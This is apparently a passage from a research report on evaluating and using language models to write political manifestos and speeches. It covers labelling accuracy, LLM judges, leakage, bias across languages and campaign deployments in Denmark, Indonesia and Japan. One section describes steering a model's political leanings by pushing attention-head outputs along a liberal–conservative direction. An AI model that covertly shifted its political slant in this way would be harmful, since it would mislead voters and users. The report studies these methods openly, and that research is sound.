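A party's real manifestos also differ from each other, so the natural baseline for D is the difference between its last two. If that difference is 0.25, a synthetic manifesto with a D of 0.25 is as close to the real one as those two are to each other.

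The harder part is getting the labels. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested how well models assign the Manifesto Project's categories, using 150,000 statements from 513 manifestos in 32 languages. The models got a list of the 56 categories with some rules and examples, and had to choose one for each statement. Four cheap models chose the right category 21% to 34% of the time. Li and Fang also gave 30,000 of the statements to four stronger models:

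| Model | Right category | Right domain, wrong category | Wrong domain or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 22% | 47% |

The strong models chose the wrong broad domain about twice as often as they chose the wrong category within the right domain, such as recognising a promise as economic but confusing a subsidy with a regulation. The cheap models, even when told the right domain and shown only its categories, were wrong almost half the time. The sample was designed to include many rare categories, so the figures for an ordinary manifesto could be different.

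Human coders aren't very consistent either. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit asked trained coders to label excerpts for which the Manifesto Project had a master version. From their published data, Li and Fang calculated an average exact agreement of 47% for a British excerpt and 60% for one from New Zealand. The best model's 48% falls between these two figures, but the comparison isn't fair because the excerpts were short, in English and more than a decade old.

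Some labelling errors affect the left-right score more than others. Three of the four strong models labelled 60% to 64% of statements opposing economic growth as environmental protection. This distorts the content check but doesn't change the left-right score, since neither category counts towards it. Confusing incentives for business with market regulation does change the score, because incentives count as right-wing and regulation as left-wing. Qwen Flash, one of the cheap models, made this mistake for 26.5% of statements about incentives. In a manifesto of 400 statements with 40 about incentives, it would mislabel about 11, which would move the score 5.5 points to the left.

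Accuracy also varies by language. Gemini 3.8 Flash put 61% of the Estonian statements in the right category but only 33% of the Greek ones. The countries, parties and mix of categories differ too, so the language may not be the cause. Labels for a Greek manifesto are still likely to be less reliable.

Researchers can compare a generated manifesto with real ones by having the same model label the sentences in both by category. If the model makes the same mistakes in both, most of them will cancel out in the comparison. They may not cancel completely, because generated sentences can be textbook examples of a category, which makes them easier to label.

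A model writing from memory seems likely to get the share of a manifesto given to each issue wrong. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea. The models correctly named which of four parties emphasised an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always guessing the same party. When they had to place one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, from under 1% of the manifesto to over 10%, they were right only 22% of the time, while always giving the lowest level would have scored 38%. Accuracy rose to 96% when the prompt included the true levels for all four parties.

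Although the study tested answers to questions rather than manifestos, it suggests that a manifesto generated for a Japanese party would reflect that the party cares more about welfare than its rivals do, but might give welfare the wrong amount of space. Including each topic's share of the party's last manifesto in the prompt should help.

A generated manifesto can match a real one in the share of statements it gives each topic and still make different promises. Both could devote 20% of their statements to welfare while one promises free childcare and the other higher pensions, so someone still has to read them to compare the promises.

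### Blind reading

In a blind reading, people who know the party receive real and synthetic passages in random order and say which they think are real. Party members and officials are the best readers because they are among the people who use manifestos. They might notice mistakes that the automatic checks aren't designed to catch, such as a passage that calls voters "consumers" when the party never does, or one that repeats a promise the party dropped years ago after an internal quarrel.

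Researchers who want to show that readers can't tell generated passages from real ones need many judgements, preferably from many readers. Someone who guesses on 50 passages will get 33 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 33 is good evidence that a reader can tell the difference. A score of 30 is ambiguous, since guessing produces at least that many about 10% of the time. The margin of error is roughly 1/√n for n independent judgements, or 14 percentage points for 50 judgements and 3 for 1,000.

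Party members may also recognise a real passage because they helped to write it or have quoted it on doorsteps. They could then tell it from synthetic text even if the synthetic text was excellent. Using unpublished drafts would avoid this. Asking readers whether they would accept each passage as their party's position also helps. If they reject a quarter of the real passages, they shouldn't be expected to accept all of the synthetic ones.

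A blind reading can't replace a discriminator test, because readers and classifiers detect different things. A reader may miss that a model uses "ensure" three times as often as the party does, which a classifier would detect quickly. A reader can also like a generated text because it is clearer than the party's usual writing, even though that difference makes it a worse imitation.

### When similar models write and judge

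Expert readers are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a model instead. *ParliaBench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic British parliamentary speeches, prompts a model to act as a specialist with 20 years of experience and judge whether a speech sounds genuine, given the party and topic. This is cheaper and repeatable, but if the writing and judging models were trained on similar text, they may reproduce the same errors about how, for example, a Conservative backbencher talks. The judge will then rate a caricature as genuine.

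Halterman's populism classifier similarly did much better on sentences from the model that wrote its training data than on real manifestos.

Using a judge from another company is a limited safeguard because, as Denney and DiGiuseppe warn, agreement among models can reflect shared errors. Corti and Siraj used models from three companies and found that they disagreed more about the parties they got wrong. But the correlations were only 0.36 for the environment and 0.43 for climate, so the models could agree with one another and still be far from the experts.

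Revising a prompt until the text passes the judge creates a similar problem. The final text passes because the researcher selected it for passing, just as the best of Halterman's 56 combinations was the one whose tweets had the lowest accuracy. Researchers should first test the judge on real manifestos with human labels, and save at least one check, ideally the human readers, for the finished text.

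### When the model has already seen the real manifesto

Manifestos are public, so the real one may be in a model's training data. Researchers call this leakage, and it can affect both the model that writes the manifesto and the model that judges it. A model that reproduces a party's 2021 manifesto from memory will do well on every check here, but that doesn't show it could write the party's next one. Searching for long runs of words that appear in both texts will catch direct copying but not close paraphrase.

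A model used as a judge may recognise the party and score its reputation instead of the text. Benoit and colleagues tested for this by removing party names from the summaries that their models scored. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the names made almost no difference. But fewer than half of the summaries had contained a name, and a summary that calls for Scottish independence identifies its party even without one. Corti and Siraj instructed their models to ignore party identity but included a party label with every batch of sentences. They plan to repeat the work without the labels.

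Text published after a model was trained gives a cleaner test because the model can't have memorized it. Le Mens and Gallego included 899 tweets that members of the US Congress had published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the best models still agreed closely with human raters. Models that write manifestos could be tested in a similar way before an election. Researchers would generate a party's manifesto without web access before the party published its own, then compare the two. They should also compare the new manifesto with the party's previous one, because a model that comes no closer than the previous manifesto has done no better than copying it.

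## Can a model write for any party, in any language?

Language models write more realistic manifestos for some parties and languages than for others. They imitate a party best when they have its own texts to learn from. Without these, they tend to make parties sound alike, and the result probably suits a mainstream party better than a nationalist one. Most of the evidence comes from English and other widely spoken languages.

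### Speeches for British parties

*ParliaBench*, the benchmark for synthetic British parliamentary speeches, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model sound more like a particular party. The researchers collected 447,778 speeches from both Houses of Parliament between 2015 and 2022 and sorted the speakers into 11 groups, which include bishops and members without a party. They fine-tuned five small open-weight models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. The original and fine-tuned versions then wrote a total of 27,560 speeches for the same parties on the same topics.

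The benchmark has 14 measures of language, coherence and political authenticity. The language measures include how predictable and varied the wording is, and the coherence measures include grammar and similarity to real speeches on the same subject. A judge model also gives six scores, each out of 10, including one for authenticity.

Two of the authenticity measures use embeddings. For "party alignment", a program averages the embeddings of a party's real speeches and calculates how similar a generated speech is to that average, with 1 as the maximum. "Political spectrum alignment" does the same for positions from far left (−6) to far right (+6). It finds the position whose average is most similar to the speech, then reduces the score if that is the wrong position:

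score = similarity × (1 − distance / 12)

A speech with a similarity of 0.6 that lands three points from the intended position therefore scores 0.6 × (1 − 3/12) = 0.45.

Fine-tuning significantly improved scores in 45 of the 70 combinations of model and measure. Party alignment rose for four of the five models, for example from 0.50 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's marks for authenticity were less consistent, rising from 3.0 to 6.1 for Yi 6B but falling from 6.6 to 5.7 for Qwen2 7B.

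The table shows the average party alignment of the fine-tuned models for each group.

| Group | Real speeches | Party alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bishops | 1,150 | 0.60 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 6,610 | 0.60 |
| Scottish National Party | 23,562 | 0.59 |
| Labour | 108,831 | 0.59 |
| Green Party | 1,992 | 0.58 |
| Plaid Cymru | 2,229 | 0.57 |
| Liberal Democrats | 23,517 | 0.57 |
| Crossbench (independent members of the Lords) | 11,878 | 0.57 |
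| Non-affiliated | 1,713 | 0.55 |
| Conservative | 263,513 | 0.55 |
| Independent | 2,783 | 0.54 |

The researchers attribute good scores to plentiful data and a coherent ideology. The amount of data doesn't explain much, because the Conservatives gave 59% of the speeches and came second from last, while the bishops gave the fewest and came first. Coherence fits the scores better, since independent members have little in common with each other, and the Conservatives were in government throughout the period, so their speeches range from ministers' answers on every subject to backbenchers' complaints.

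But part of the pattern arises because the more a party's speeches vary, the further a typical one is from the party's average. Real Conservative speeches would probably also get low scores, so the ranking may reflect how varied each party's speeches are more than how well the models imitate them. Dividing each score by the average for the party's real speeches would help correct for this. The differences between parties are also small. On a combined measure of difficulty, they were not significant, and the Democratic Unionists came out as the hardest to imitate despite being near the top of the table.

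Before fine-tuning, one model wrote a Conservative speech on the Gulf that praised the European Union's role in the world and urged [SYNTH] "all Member States to join us". After fine-tuning, the speeches sound much more like those in the House of Commons, with thanks to ministers and references to honourable friends, but they still contain strange mistakes. One of the highest-scoring speeches, written for a Scottish National Party member, discusses floods in Wales. Another, set in 2018, places the atomic bombing of Japan 70 years earlier instead of 73. The benchmark doesn't check facts, and no human readers judged the speeches.

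*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) found that members of the public judged a model's imitations more authentic and relevant than the real people's answers. Readers may prefer text that fits their idea of a politician, even if it doesn't match what the politician thinks.

### Swiss candidates in three languages

*Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024), an early multilingual study, compared a model's output with real answers, using comments from smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Candidates for the national parliament answer a questionnaire there and can explain each answer in a comment. The dataset contained about 100,000 comments on roughly 200 questions, from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023.

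They first asked ChatGPT to answer as a member of each party. One question was whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. ChatGPT said yes in almost the same words for all four governing parties, even the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, on pairs of comments. Each pair had one comment from the requested party and one from a different party, on the same question and in the same language. The method, ORPO, combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty that is larger when the model finds the wrong party's comment more likely:

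penalty = −ln(r / (1 + r)), where r = odds of the right comment / odds of the wrong one

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the average probability per token. If p is 0.5 for both comments, r is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If training raises p to 0.6 for the right comment and lowers it to 0.4 for the wrong one, r rises to 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 and the penalty falls to 0.37. The model learns how Swiss candidates write from ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty trains it to distinguish one party from another.

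For the test, Stammbach and colleagues held back questions from 2023 that had not come up in earlier elections. They compared the models' answers with the candidates' real comments using MAUVE, which scores two collections of text higher the more similar they are.

| Model | Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | instructions only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | instructions only | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | instructions only | 0.24 |
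| Llama 3 8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | a few examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | ORPO | 0.64 |

Training made a small model much better than the far larger GPT-4o. Adding a few real comments to the prompt doubled ChatGPT's score. Some of these gains probably come from style, since candidates write short, blunt comments and chatbots write polished paragraphs. But a political science graduate who compared pairs of answers also preferred the ORPO model's answers about 60% of the time. It usually won because it got the party's position right, although its answers were often slightly less nuanced.

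The results don't show how well the model did in each language. About 76% of the training comments were in German, 22% in French and 2% in Italian, with none in Romansh, the fourth national language. Only about 120 of the 5,488 test comments were in Italian, so the model could have failed on all of them with almost no effect on the overall score.

These models are now old, and current ones probably know more about Swiss parties, but models still tend to flatten political differences. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had open-weight models play the part of real voters in Chile, France and Brazil. In their main comparisons, the simulated voters' preferences had at most about a tenth of the variance of the real voters' preferences. The prompts gave each voter's position as a number on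 a left-right scale. When the researchers told one model that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right", it changed 20% to 28% of its choices. Someone who wants a manifesto for a party at "3 out of 10" should therefore explain the scale or, better, describe the party's positions.

### The right order but the wrong amounts

The models in Attia and Chudziak's study could often identify the Japanese or South Korean party that emphasised an issue most, but could not accurately estimate how much space a party gave it. Most of their errors were overestimates. They rated an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, while the manifesto data supported this in only 34% of cases. Because the models overestimated fairly consistently, their estimates mostly preserved the order of the parties. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by these estimates, the top party was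 correct 53% of the time, about as often as when they asked the models for a ranking directly.

This would be a problem in a generated manifesto, because the shares of all the issues must add up to 100%. Suppose a party gives 40% of its manifesto to welfare and 2% to each of five minor issues. If a model raises each minor issue to 8%, together they take up 40% of the manifesto instead of 10%, and much of that extra space would probably come from welfare. The party might still write more about welfare than its rivals do, but its manifesto would look like a list of every issue a party could care about.

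Attia and Chudziak tested emphasis, not whether a party supports or opposes something. They cite work by Caliskan and colleagues in which models placed ideologically extreme parties closer to the centre than human coders did. If the same happens when models write, a manifesto written for a radical party will be too moderate.

Models probably do worst with small parties. Attia and Chudziak used only the four largest parties in each country because, in a pilot, the models had too little information about minor ones. Models do much better when given a manifesto, and those in Corti and Siraj's study put European parties in nearly the same order as experts did. So a small party is better off giving the model its past manifestos than relying on the model's training data.

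### Bits per character

There is a way to measure how familiar a party's language is to a model without asking it any questions. The less probable a text is to a model, the more it "surprises" the model. Researchers usually express this in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a token with a probability of 1/4 costs two, and so on. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives bits per character (BPC):

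BPC = −log₂ p(W) / C

where p(W) is the probability of the whole text and C is its number of characters.

The five tokens of the earlier example, "We will lower rents.", cost the following:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| will | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| lower | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| rents | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| . | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Total | 0.00006 | 14.02 |

The sentence has 20 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so its BPC is 14.02 / 20 = 0.70. If the model had given "rents" a probability of only 0.01, that word would have contributed 6.64 bits and the BPC would have been 0.90.

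BPC is useful for comparing parties that write in the same language, but less useful for comparing languages. The word for a coup is "Putsch" in German and "puč" in Czech. If each word takes 12 bits to encode, the BPC is 2 in German and 4 in Czech, only because the Czech word has half as many letters.

### Which parties surprise models most

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) applies this method to manifestos published since 2018, national parliamentary debates since 2022, and European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011. Together the texts cover 37 languages. The study tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

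Lerner and Yvon sorted the texts by length and sampled them so that every party in a language had a similar mix of short and long ones. They had to correct for length because a model predicts later words better when it has more context, which gives long texts a lower BPC than short ones. Without the correction, the texts of a party that writes short sentences would seem harder to predict than they are.

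In most languages, the parties still differed significantly. The table shows the results for Portugal with the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Because the lengths are matched, the average bits per text can be compared between parties, but not between manifestos and debates.

| Party | Position | Manifestos | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Bloc | radical left | 125 | 574 |
| Communist Party | communist | 120 | 539 |
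| Livre | green left | 122 | 598 |
| Socialist Party | centre-left | 117 | 521 |
| People-Animals-Nature | animal rights and environment | 113 | 570 |
| Social Democratic Party | centre-right | 126 | 556 |
| Liberal Initiative | liberal | 127 | 579 |
| CDS – People's Party | conservative | 124 | 596 |
| Chega | far right | 141 | 592 |

Lerner and Yvon describe the Left Bloc and Chega as the most surprising parties and the Socialists as the least. This is clearly right for Chega's manifestos, which take more bits to encode than any other party's in all ten models. The other results fit the description less well. Livre and the conservative CDS are slightly more surprising than Chega in the debates, and the least surprising manifestos are those of People-Animals-Nature, not the Socialists.

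To compare types of party across countries, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages, from 0 points for the most surprising to 4 for the least. A model that treated all the families alike would give each an average of 2. Social democratic parties averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, while nationalist and radical right parties averaged only 0.4 to 0.8, which means they came last or nearly last in almost every language.

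In the European Parliament speeches, being on the right doesn't by itself make a party's text harder for a model to predict. Llama 3.1 70B did have a higher BPC (bits per character) for members outside any group, many of them on the far right, than for the Socialists and Democrats (1.02 against 0.94). Over a sentence of 100 characters, that is a difference of 8 bits, which makes a sentence from the members outside any group 2⁸ = 256 times less probable. But the Eurosceptic group to which UKIP belonged had a BPC of 0.95, the same as the mainstream centre-right, while the greens had 1.01.

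The pattern hardly changed between the base and instruction-following versions, which suggests that it comes from the original training text. It also appeared in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The largest commercial models could be different, since Lerner and Yvon didn't test any.

### Does surprise mean worse writing?

Models probably translate a political group's speeches less well when the group's language is more surprising to them. Lerner and Yvon tested this on European Parliament speeches across 420 language pairs. The more surprising a group's human translations were to a model, the worse the model's own translations tended to be, with rank correlations from −0.64 to −0.95 on the better of two quality measures. These correlations are rough because there were only eight groups.

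They didn't test original writing. There is good reason to expect a similar effect there, because a model writes by choosing probable words and will rarely produce sentences to which it assigns low probability. If asked for a Chega manifesto with no other help, it would probably write something more conventional than Chega does.

But a high BPC can also just mean that a text is unfamiliar to the models. Chega dates only from 2019, so they had less of its writing to learn from. BPC was also measured without any past manifestos in the prompt, and a sentence that is improbable on its own may be quite likely after 20 pages by the same party. Political clichés are very predictable, so a low BPC isn't a sign of quality either. BPC is therefore best used as a warning about which parties need the most examples and the closest checking.

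### Political leanings in 14 languages

When a prompt leaves a question open, the model has to fill the gap, and its own leanings may affect the text. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether these leanings depend on the language. They gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. This online questionnaire uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. They asked each question in 11 ways to check that the results didn't depend on one wording.

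Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often stayed closer to the centre or moved the other way. The smaller Aya Expanse model, with 8 billion parameters, scored as authoritarian right in Turkish. For the larger Aya Expanse model, 53 of the 91 possible pairs of the fourteen languages differed significantly on the social scale and 44 on the economic one.

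This doesn't mean that a Turkish manifesto will come out right-wing, because the test forces a choice between four answers and uses mostly Western political categories. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a 2026 study of Switzerland, shows how much the results depend on the questions. On smartvote's questionnaire, 66 models came out to the left of the average member of parliament. But when the researchers gave nine models the official booklets for real referendums and asked them to vote, two voted no 83% to 94% of the time, whichever side of politics the proposal came from. Agreement between a model's answers in different languages ranged from 50% to 98%.

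Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to change the leanings of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, without changing its prompt or retraining it. They used about 1,300 liberal and 1,300 conservative texts in English to find the 256 attention heads that best distinguished the two. Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. For each head, they took the average output for liberal texts and for conservative texts, and used the difference as a direction, v. While the model was answering, they pushed its output along that direction:

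new output = old output + α × σ × v

α sets the strength of the push, and σ adjusts for how much that head's output normally varies. The push moved the English answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings. The directions came from English texts but also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model represents political differences similarly across languages.

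The cost varied a lot. The table shows the average number of unusable answers, such as refusals, with α at 25.

| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

A method that works well in English can fail in another language, and it may fail in only one political direction. Changing a model's answers to a questionnaire is also much easier than making it write like a particular party. Most people who want a manifesto would do better to describe the party's positions in the prompt and check the result in each language.

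### Writing directly or translating from English

A party that needs a manifesto in Polish can have a model write it in Polish, or write it in English and then translate it. English is usually a model's strongest language, and a single English draft is easier to check and reuse. But translation adds errors to those already in the draft.

Research on real manifestos gives some idea of how common these errors are. Plenter (2023), in *Advantages and pitfalls of machine translation for party research*, used DeepL to translate more than 200 European manifestos. To check the quality, she had it translate seven German manifestos into English and back, then compared 80 sentences from each with the original. She found 24 clear errors in 560 sentences, or about 4%. 21% of the sentences came back word for word, and most of the others were paraphrases.

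She also compared German, Estonian, Italian and Polish originals with their English translations, using Wordfish, a program that estimates a text's political position from how often it uses each word. The positions were generally close, and the translations didn't lean consistently left or right. The match was worst for Polish. It was good for Estonian, which has only about 1.2 million native speakers, so the size of a language doesn't seem to determine how well the positions match.

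This is good enough for a researcher who wants to compare parties' positions. A party has stricter requirements, because it may have spent weeks negotiating the exact wording of a promise, and a paraphrase can reopen the argument. Some terms are also unclear when translated literally. Plenter gives the example of "Zwei-Prozent-Ziel" (two-percent target), the common German name for NATO's guideline on defence spending. A reader who doesn't follow the debate wouldn't know what the two percent refers to.

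The study can't show which method is better for generated manifestos, because DeepL translated text that people had written in their own language, and the only translation out of English was into German. A manifesto that a model drafts in English could have problems that even a perfect translation wouldn't fix, such as assumptions about British or American institutions. It might also have the left-libertarian leanings that Gurgurov and colleagues found strongest in English. If Lerner and Yvon are right, translation will be least accurate for parties whose languages the model was trained on least.

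Writing directly in the party's language, with its past manifestos in the prompt, therefore looks like the better default. The Swiss results support giving the model real examples, and Lerner and Yvon's results support taking extra care with nationalist parties. The most convincing test would be to produce the same manifesto both ways and have native speakers read the two versions blind.

### Smaller languages

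Much of the encouraging evidence on smaller languages is about reading rather than writing. The Estonian result, for example, shows that a program can translate a real Estonian manifesto into English without changing its apparent position, but not that a model can write one that an Estonian party would accept.

Lerner and Yvon's study covers the most languages but has little data for the smaller ones. It excludes Latvian and Galician from the manifesto comparison because fewer than two parties had at least 100 texts. It includes Icelandic and Ukrainian, with only 63 texts per party. The parties often didn't differ significantly in these two languages, but so few texts could easily fail to reveal a real difference. The comparison of party families covers ten languages, of which Slovenian has the fewest speakers.

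The other studies have different gaps. Gurgurov and colleagues included Slovenian but no Baltic or Nordic language. Attia and Chudziak asked models about Japanese and South Korean parties only in English, and the models might have done better or worse in Japanese or Korean. The Swiss study's Italian answers need a separate test before anyone can rely on them.

Some of this would be easy to fix. Measuring BPC requires only a party's texts and an open-weight model, with no labels or native-speaking coders, so researchers could add older manifestos or parties' press releases for languages such as Latvian. Judging whether a model writes well in those languages is harder, because it requires people who speak them and know the parties.

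## Which parties and candidates already use language models to write?

Political campaigns began using language models well before researchers knew how well the models write for a particular party or in a particular language. Campaigns use them mainly to write texts from scratch, summarise what voters want, translate finished texts and edit drafts. A candidate who asks a chatbot for a whole speech, rather than just a livelier opening, may end up with promises that came from the model.

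Summarising voters' views is the best documented of these uses, because Team Mirai, a small Japanese party, has put much of the process online. Most of the evidence for writing and editing comes from what the people involved told journalists. Translation is the hardest to trace, since a campaign has little reason to say who or what translated a leaflet.

The known cases are also unusual, because most involve people who advertise their use of AI and others came out by accident. A council candidate who gets a chatbot to write a leaflet has no reason to mention it. Pictures and video are also easier to notice than text. ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that a researcher analysed about 69,000 AI-generated posts from Germany's 2025 election campaign, and many of these were probably pictures or video.

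### A Danish party with a chatbot as its leader

The Synthetic Party was an art project in which a language model wrote a party programme. The Danish artist collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation, a Danish non-profit for art and technology, founded it in May 2022. The party's figurehead was a chatbot, Leader Lars. Vice's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI* reports that its makers built the chatbot from the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970, and that the party wanted to represent the 20% of Danes who don't vote.

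People could talk to the party's chatbot, Leader Lars, on Discord, a chat service, and it gathered data from these conversations, according to Hearing (2022) in *Fortune*. One of the party's policies was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish salary.

In an interview quoted in Aarhus University's *Article on Asker Bryld Staunæs' project and the importance of language*, the party's founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, says he wanted Leader Lars to simulate the "messy language" of people who care about politics but have no training in public speaking. This is a sensible aim for anyone who wants synthetic text to sound real, since the chatbots in the Swiss study were much more polished than the candidates.

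Leader Lars couldn't be a candidate, so the party's human members promised to carry out its platform. People also chose which parties' texts to use and which voters to represent, so the model was the author only in a limited sense. They chose fringe parties' programmes to represent Danes who don't vote. Those Danes could have voted for a fringe party and didn't, so there is little reason to think that a mixture of fringe programmes reflects what they want. People who chat with a bot on Discord probably aren't typical non-voters either.

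The Synthetic Party was open about its use of AI, which was the point of the project. It needed 20,000 signatures to stand in the November 2022 election and had 11 in the run-up, according to Dataconomy, a technology news site. The party is good evidence that people could produce a party programme this way in 2022, but it never reached the ballot, so voters had no chance to accept or reject the programme.

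### Speeches to order in Indonesia

Pemilu.AI was a commercial service for ordinary candidates. Yose Rizal, an Indonesian political consultant, launched it in Jakarta on 20 July 2023, seven months before the country's general elections. It could produce slogans, speeches, captions for social media and advertisements, according to Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023).

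Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) describes an app that combined demographic data with material from news websites and social media. Candidates listed their political priorities and chose how they wanted to come across. Rizal said the most popular choices were "humble" and "religious". OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then wrote text for that candidate and constituency.

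This is prompting, with software filling in most of the prompt, much as Halterman filled in a country and a language. Suppose a candidate in a fishing district enters "better schools" as a priority and chooses "humble". If the local news is full of complaints about the price of boat fuel, the software might open the speech with fuel, which the candidate never entered, then move on to schools and include a modest story about the candidate's own education.

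If many candidates ask the same models to make them sound humble and religious, their speeches may sound alike. Rivals in one district could get similar speeches, since Pemilu.AI would collect the same local news for both. Nobody has published a set of the app's speeches that researchers could use to check this.

Rizal said he had sold the service to 700 legislative candidates, but Reuters couldn't confirm this. Its report doesn't name any buyers or quote a speech, so it is unclear how much candidates changed the text before using it, or whether they told audiences where it came from. Some may have paid for the app but used only the slogans, or nothing at all.

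The people involved also had reasons to describe the service differently. At the launch, Rizal called it the "first generative AI technology-based campaign platform in the world". In January 2024 OpenAI updated its rules, which prohibited using its technology for political campaigning. Rizal then told Reuters that Pemilu.AI did not engage "in the creation of political campaigns" and only supported candidates' decisions. His statement is hard to reconcile with the slogans and speeches that Pemilu.AI writes.

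OpenAI said an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in Indonesia's election. But nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that OpenAI's models powered many of the AI tools in use, and the digital coordinator for Prabowo Subianto, who went on to win the presidency, said they powered his campaign's platform. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks OpenAI's picture of how people use its models is probably inaccurate. Biddle, a journalist at Coda Story, says the Indonesian campaigns plainly violated OpenAI's policies by using its models. There is solid evidence that Pemilu.AI existed and could write speeches, but only weak evidence of how many candidates delivered them.

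### When nobody reads the text first

Campaign chatbots write to voters directly, so nobody in the campaign can check every answer first, as a candidate can with a speech. In December 2023, Prabowo's campaign launched a chatbot that told users Indonesia's state ideology has seven pillars. It has five, which Indonesians learn at school. The chatbot soon went offline and had not returned by the week before the vote. Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's opponents, launched his own chatbot on WhatsApp in January 2024 to answer questions about his policies.

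Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, used a similar tool on a larger scale when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. If only one answer in 200 had misstated his policies, voters would have received about 43 wrong answers in his name. Schneier and Sanders don't give an error rate, but researchers could easily estimate one by comparing a random sample of the answers with the manifesto.

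### A manifesto that voters could change by chatting

In 2024 Anno also put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it, and invited the public to propose changes to his policies. One user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can make babies seriously ill. Anno's team accepted the change within a day. Such funding later became national policy, although Schneier and Sanders don't claim that the manifesto contributed to this. Anno came fifth out of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

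For the 2025 election to the upper house of Japan's parliament, Anno and his collaborators founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"). Few voters know how to use GitHub, so the founders also built a chatbot called Idobata. A voter tells it in ordinary Japanese what the manifesto should promise, and the chatbot turns the conversation into a proposed change and files it on GitHub. For example, a voter's complaint that her mother can't manage an online tax form could become a proposal to add telephone support to the section on digital services. The policy team handles the proposals, and Anno decides which to accept.

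Nishio (2025), in *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*, counts 8,559 proposals to the party's "Talking Manifesto". The party added 192 of them directly to the manifesto, 159 on policy and 33 on the system itself. The team closed another 95 with a "thank you" label, which it used when it combined several related proposals and couldn't say exactly what each had contributed. Schneier and Sanders give a total of about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them generated by the chatbot. They say the party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot.

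The figures are closer than they look if Nishio counted only what came through the chatbot. They also make it possible to compare the chatbot with other ways of proposing a change:

| Election and source | How the suggestion arrived | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Nishio | GitHub | 104 | 85 | 82% |
| 2025, Nishio | chatbot | 8,559 | 192 | 2% |
| 2025, Schneier and Sanders | chatbot | about 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
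| 2025, Schneier and Sanders | other routes | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |

The last row comes from subtraction, and because 98% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 65% to nearly 100%. Even so, the gap is very large. This is probably partly because editing a document on GitHub takes effort, so people who do it tend to have something specific in mind, while a chatbot can turn any passing thought into a formal proposal. Some of the other suggestions may have been corrections by people close to the party. Schneier and Sanders note that some changes accepted in 2024 were technical updates.

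The chatbot made it much easier to contribute but only somewhat easier to have an effect. Between the two elections the number of proposals rose 82-fold, but by Nishio's count, which includes the "thank you" cases, the number the party used only tripled. *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025), a set of notes on how to use the proposals as data, puts the total at just over 1,700 on 30 May 2025, so most of the rest arrived in the last weeks before the July election. Someone also had to read all 8,559 proposals, which would take 428 hours at three minutes each.

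Nishio describes the 192 proposals as "direct merges", which on GitHub means adding a proposed change to the document. The chatbot therefore probably wrote some of the manifesto's published wording, although the ideas came from voters and the party approved the changes. Humans controlled the text more closely than in Denmark.

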